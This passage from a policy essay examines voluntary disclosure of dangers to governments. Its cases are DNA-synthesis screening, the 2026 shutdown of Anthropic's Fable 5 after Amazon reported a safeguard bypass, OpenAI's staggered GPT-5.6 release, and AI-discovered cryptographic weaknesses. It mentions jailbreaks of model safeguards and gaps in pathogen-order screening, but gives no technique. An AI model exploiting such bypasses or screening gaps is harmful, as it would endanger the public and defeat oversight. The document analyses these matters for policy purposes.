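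FireEye's disclosure met all four conditions within hours for the purpose of getting federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. CISA already had the power to order this and used it on the night of 13 December 2020. A reporting duty for companies needed a new legal instrument, and that condition is still only partly met. Congress passed the law in 15 months, but the rule that would put it into effect was still unfinished almost six years after FireEye's disclosure. Companies that supported a reporting duty in general could still object to almost every detail of it.

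### Companies that sell synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis companies build DNA from a sequence of genetic letters that the customer sends, then post it. Nearly all customers are doing ordinary research, but the service could also help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2002, scientists in New York reported that they had made poliovirus from DNA bought by mail. Four years later, a journalist at *The Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

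In 2009 five of the leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol. Each member would compare every gene order with a database of dangerous pathogens, check who the customer was, keep records for eight years, and contact the authorities about suspicious orders. The members said they made about 80 per cent of the world's commercial synthetic genes. By adopting the protocol, they publicly acknowledged that their product could be misused, and their reports of suspicious orders could alert officials to a particular buyer.

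The US government believed the companies, and in October 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance asking all American suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. A 2023 revision, also voluntary, covered shorter pieces of DNA and makers of machines that let laboratories print their own DNA.

Voluntary screening has the same weakness as voluntary disclosure. A company that screens must pay experts to examine suspicious orders, and it loses customers who dislike the questions. Screening has become a larger share of the price of DNA as that price has fallen. A dangerous buyer can also go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so careful companies bear the cost without fully removing the danger. Screening can also fail. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza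 virus, 36 filled the orders.

The Biden administration tried to use federal funding to compel screening. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. The requirement was due to apply from spring 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement and verifiable screening. The office missed the deadline, which left suppliers unsure what to prepare for.

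Even a completed framework would leave out buyers without federal funds. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a January 2026 bill by Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, would cover them by directing the commerce secretary to issue binding regulations. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) explains that suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers. Suppliers would also face audits, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

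The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill and noted that many leading American biotechnology companies already followed the standards it would set. The law would therefore cost those companies little but be expensive for their less careful competitors. They would want such a law whether they were trying to keep competitors out or were tired of losing orders to suppliers that don't screen. The cost to small suppliers depends partly on the audits. Screening itself need not be a large barrier, because non-profit groups offer free software for it.

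The bill had powerful support but made little progress. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026) argued that economic interests, security interests and the industry's expertise all favoured universal screening. The security group NTI also endorsed the bill. Yet in April, AIP's tracker *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* listed no action on the bill since its introduction. Like the pending AI bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

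After 17 years of openness, the United States still had no general law requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Other laws restrict the possession and export of some dangerous genetic material, but a supplier can comply with them without checking every order. The companies' voluntary screening was part of the reason. It already covered most of the market, so officials could treat the problem as largely solved. They also worried that strict rules would send customers to foreign suppliers.

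No event forced Congress to act, either. The chemical industry faced a treaty with a fixed start date and trade penalties for countries that did not join, and the cyberattack reporting law followed two famous break-ins. But nobody is known to have carried out an attack with a virus built from mail-order DNA. If screening helped prevent such an attack, it also removed the most likely reason for Congress to make screening compulsory.

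The gene-synthesis companies had met the first two of the four conditions by 2010. The third remains unmet for a general duty to screen, because no agency has clear authority to make every supplier screen every order. Presidents can require screening more narrowly through the terms of research grants, but none did so until 2024. The next administration reopened the question within days of the requirement's planned start date.

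## What followed when AI executives reported capabilities in 2026

The gene-synthesis companies were still waiting for a general law after 17 years. AI executives who reported dangerous capabilities in 2026 got a response much sooner, in one case within about a day. The government responded without new laws, using requests, public advice, an executive order and an existing export power.

### Anthropic's briefings on Mythos

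The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model through an accidental data leak on 26 March. Three days later, Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" that year, according to NCT (2026), a news site relaying an Axios report. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reported that the company had by then briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and other senior officials. Anthropic said the briefings covered both attack and defence, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

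It is unclear whether the first briefing came before the leak. If it came after, Anthropic volunteered details of a model that officials would soon have asked about anyway.

The NSA got access to the model, while CISA got only the briefing and the public only a detailed technical report. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), praised the process as public-spirited. Others thought Anthropic had oversold the danger. The Next Web described a demonstration by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, in which eight much smaller models detected a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. The criticism was fair for that one example, but Mythos differed from older models mainly in turning flaws into working attacks.

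Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed the briefings while the company was suing the Defense Department (Çelebi, 2026). The government's first reaction was to seek the model for its own use. By 16 April the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview in federal agencies (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026), even as other officials tried to blacklist the company. The main formal response, an executive order on voluntary testing, came in June, eight weeks after the announcement.

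The restricted release later damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, the Washington Post reported. The company had told the government early what Mythos could do, but was slower to disclose who was getting it. According to the Post's report, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get the model, many of them abroad. The administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

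### Jassy's report and the shutdown of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to make it suitable for the general public. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks.

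Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan, citing sources familiar with Amazon, report that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon gave officials a written report on the flaw but has declined to discuss the conversations.

On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. By 10 p.m., about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

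### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

American export rules treat some transfers inside the United States as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign citizen, this may count as an export to the engineer's home country, and the company may need a licence. Lutnick's letter applied the idea to anyone using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

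The Commerce Department normally controls a product by publishing a regulation. It can act faster by privately sending a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export needs a licence. The government didn't publish the June letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law allows such letters for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security called the June order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

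Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply that evening only by cutting off everyone, including the Americans it could in principle have kept serving. It said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other AI companies to consider whether they also needed ways to check nationality.

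The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and that Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. A method of bypassing a model's cybersecurity safeguards also has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. Ten days earlier, the president's executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

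### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 returned to general use after about three weeks offline.

ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* sets out the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. It added safeguards that blocked Amazon's technique in most cases, and admitted they would also block some harmless requests. It promised the government more early access to models that could affect national security, as well as information about misuse and ways to bypass its safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious such flaws are.

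The government imposed a restriction, then removed it partly in return for future disclosures. Under the test American courts use for public records, information Anthropic supplies under this arrangement probably counts as voluntary unless a licence condition or another legal power requires it. But the company knew that officials had imposed a restriction the last time they were dissatisfied.

### Two accounts of 12 June

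Anthropic thinks it was open with the government and got an abrupt and unexplained order in return. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times of the 9 June release and that they did not object. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none of them found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

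Officials say Anthropic wouldn't listen. David Sacks, who still advised the president on technology, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks rejected the claim that the flaw was minor, because Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said a pause or a fix would have prevented the order.

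The earlier notifications don't help Anthropic much, because officials who raised no objection before 9 June hadn't yet heard about a flaw Amazon found after the release. It also seems clear that Anthropic declined to withdraw the models when officials first asked. Its later safeguards show that it could at least partly fix the problem, though probably not in 90 minutes.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic gave her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen judge, but the administration has published nothing to contradict her.

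The government's explanations also aren't very consistent. Sacks said the controls should end once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A source told Semafor that the White House was also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the flaw. If officials were mainly worried about their own defences or about China, fixing the flaw on Friday might not have satisfied them.

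### How much Jassy's call caused

Jassy's call probably determined when the government acted, but it was only one of the reasons it did. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The dispute over the list of Mythos users had already made security officials suspicious. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

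Nobody has publicly identified those companies or explained what they said. If they had found problems themselves, the government would have heard a similar warning even without Jassy. If they were passing on Amazon's findings, they added little evidence, though officials may have treated the six calls as independent confirmations.

Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar ability even though nobody had publicly reported a way past its safeguards. This suggests that the models' abilities worried officials more than Amazon's discovery did. Without the call, the administration might well have restricted Fable 5 anyway, but perhaps later, more narrowly or by request. The call still mattered, because an official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company reported the flaw.

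An executive who reports a danger can't decide how officials will use the report. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. By their account, he had described a danger common to all frontier models, but the government restricted only one company's models.

### Judging a report about another company's product

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so the shutdown hurt Amazon. People usually find a report more credible when it damages whoever makes it. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, which compete with Anthropic's, and it has cloud customers to protect from hackers. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon stood to gain or lose overall.

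Officials should therefore ask about a reporter's interests but rely mainly on the evidence. They can repeat the test and run it on other models. Suppose a model with its safeguards bypassed finds 12 of 20 flaws that officials have planted in test programs. If the best other model already on sale finds 11 of them in normal use, withdrawing the first model would do little to hinder an attacker. If the other model finds only 2, the bypass is serious. Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 was an example of the first case, and the NSA had the expertise to check.

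Officials should also hear from the company that made the product, which may know of a fix or a mistake in the test. Security researchers commonly give a software maker weeks or months to repair a flaw before they publish it. Amazon told Anthropic first, but officials heard within two days of the release. A short interval is reasonable if the danger is immediate, and telling officials in confidence is much less risky than publishing. But before officials decide on a penalty based on such an early report, they should allow for how little time the maker has had to respond.

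If Jassy believed that the flaw could help people attack banks, he still had much the same reason to report it as Anthropic did. He could have reduced the risk of an overreaction by giving officials Anthropic's response and the results of the same test on other companies' models, including Amazon's. Whether he did so isn't public.

### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. It showed officials what the model could do and described its release plans. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source said the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like"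 capability.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it opened the model to what it called a small group of trusted partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and that the government responded with feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

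OpenAI published some of its evidence. The strongest version, Sol, had found the beginnings of an exploit in tests on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company has not published what it showed officials in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials saw something more alarming.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a wider release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quoted Altman as saying that the company had made "many changes" after its discussions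 with the government, though he didn't say what they were.

The White House was right that OpenAI could legally have refused. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the company was complying with a request rather than a binding order, and OpenAI didn't answer when the publication asked why. OpenAI had said publicly that cooperating was the fastest way to a general release. Anthropic's two best models were also offline when the government made its request, so officials did not need to make threats.

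### Whether early cooperation helped

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about their models before releasing them, so early cooperation probably does not explain why OpenAI faced milder consequences.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Told officials before the release | Yes | Yes |
| Already on sale when officials stepped in | Yes | No |
| Another company had reported a flaw | Yes | None known |
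| Did what officials first asked | No | Yes |
| How the government acted | Export licence requirement | Request |
| Delay or interruption for the public | About three weeks | 13 days |

The clearest difference in the companies' own behaviour is that OpenAI did what officials asked. Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI, because delaying a model disappoints customers much less than taking away one they already use. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration for months, while Altman was on good enough terms to sit beside the president at the G7 summit in June. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

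Early disclosure probably helped OpenAI by bringing out the government's objections before release. Anthropic also gave early notice, but it heard the objections after customers had the model. A company can lower the risk of late objections by asking officials directly whether they want more time, and by agreeing beforehand on what will happen if someone finds a flaw after release.

Critics worry about how such cooperation affects everyone else. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. If no company dares to refuse when officials ask it to delay a model, the officials never have to publish their criteria or defend a decision in court. OpenAI itself said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The review also missed, or didn't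 prevent, at least one serious problem, since Sol was one of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in disclosed later in July.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

The fourth disclosure stayed secret for months. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

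*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a New York Times article, based on unnamed sources, which said the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. OpenAI had reportedly told its researchers in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography.

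On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed these accounts. Even if the NSA isn't slowing AI in general, it could still have asked for a pause in this one field.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA advised operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day solve the mathematical problems that protect most current encryption. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Early warning is useful even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because every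 secret sent with the old methods may become readable in future.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American post-quantum standards. They also said they had "promptly reported" the findings to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose how they found the weaknesses or the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were or how long the government waited before warning anyone.

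Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks that Mythos Preview helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that neither affected any system in use. It makes sense to publish an attack that threatens nobody and withhold one that might. In December the government disclosed more than it had about IBM's cipher discovery in the 1970s, because it at least announced that a weakness existed.

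The announcement still caused a scare. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack that would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, described how people speculated, without the details, that criminals would soon be able to break into banks. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curve, two of the most common kinds of encryption, were affected. The Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Bitcoin fell sharply. By 5 December a US official had told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that people didn't need to hoard food.

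The government and the companies could have prevented some of this without helping attackers. Officials said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the companies waited three more days to explain that the secret findings were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers and did not weaken the post-quantum standards. Most organisations needed to know how worried to be, but not which algorithm was weak, because the advice to adopt the new standards would have been the same.

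### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should coordinate with security agencies and academic cryptographers when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research, because people trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that a government can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause might leave a weakness for an adversary to find first.

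Goldwasser's argument is strongest if foreign researchers are close behind. An American pause would mostly delay the defenders if the gap is two months, but if it is two years, a pause could give everyone time to change their encryption before there was a method for spies to steal. The companies and the NSA may have some idea of the gap, but they haven't published an estimate. The NSA's reported alternative, a small team that coordinates with the agency, would let some research continue while reducing the risk of theft. It would also exclude most of the independent experts whose scrutiny she values.

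Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and *Fortune* disclosed this alongside her article. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted her in their joint statement, have an interest in avoiding limits on their research. These interests don't make her wrong that mathematics crosses borders. But the companies can't use her argument to justify every experiment. She was defending legitimate research combined with responsible disclosure, and a method would harm people if it leaked before they had upgraded, no matter who discovered it.

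### Whether the government punished candour

None of the four cases clearly shows the government punishing a company for reporting on its own model. The April briefings helped to reopen talks between Anthropic and the White House. OpenAI's preview delayed the company by 13 days. In December the White House publicised the companies' joint statement, and the director of national intelligence praised their cooperation with the government. The harshest measure followed Amazon's report on another company's model, and Amazon suffered no known penalty for making it.

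Candour did hurt Anthropic indirectly. It had said publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and Sacks used this against it in June. A company that describes its model as a potential weapon will find it hard to persuade officials later that a gap in the safeguards is minor. It can prepare by telling them at the start what kind of flaw it would consider serious and how it would respond. Anthropic did warn at the launch of Fable 5 that people would find ways around some of its safeguards, but it had no agreed scale for judging these bypasses until after the shutdown.

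An executive who fears a similar order should compare the risk of speaking with the risk of staying silent. Suppose her model earns $100 million a week, and she thinks that reporting a flaw carries a 10 per cent chance of a three-week shutdown. The expected loss is

*0.10 × 3 × $100 million = $30 million*.

But if she says nothing, there may be a 25 per cent chance that another company reports the flaw. Officials who learn of it that way may be angrier, so suppose the chance of a shutdown is then 40 per cent. The expected loss from silence is

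*0.25 × 0.40 × 3 × $100 million = $30 million*.

On these invented figures, silence doesn't save her company anything, and reporting at least gives officials a chance to reduce the danger. Reporting compares even better if outsiders are likely to find the flaw. Amazon's researchers found one in Fable 5 within two days of its release. The comparison favours silence if the company keeps the model to itself, because no outsider can test it.
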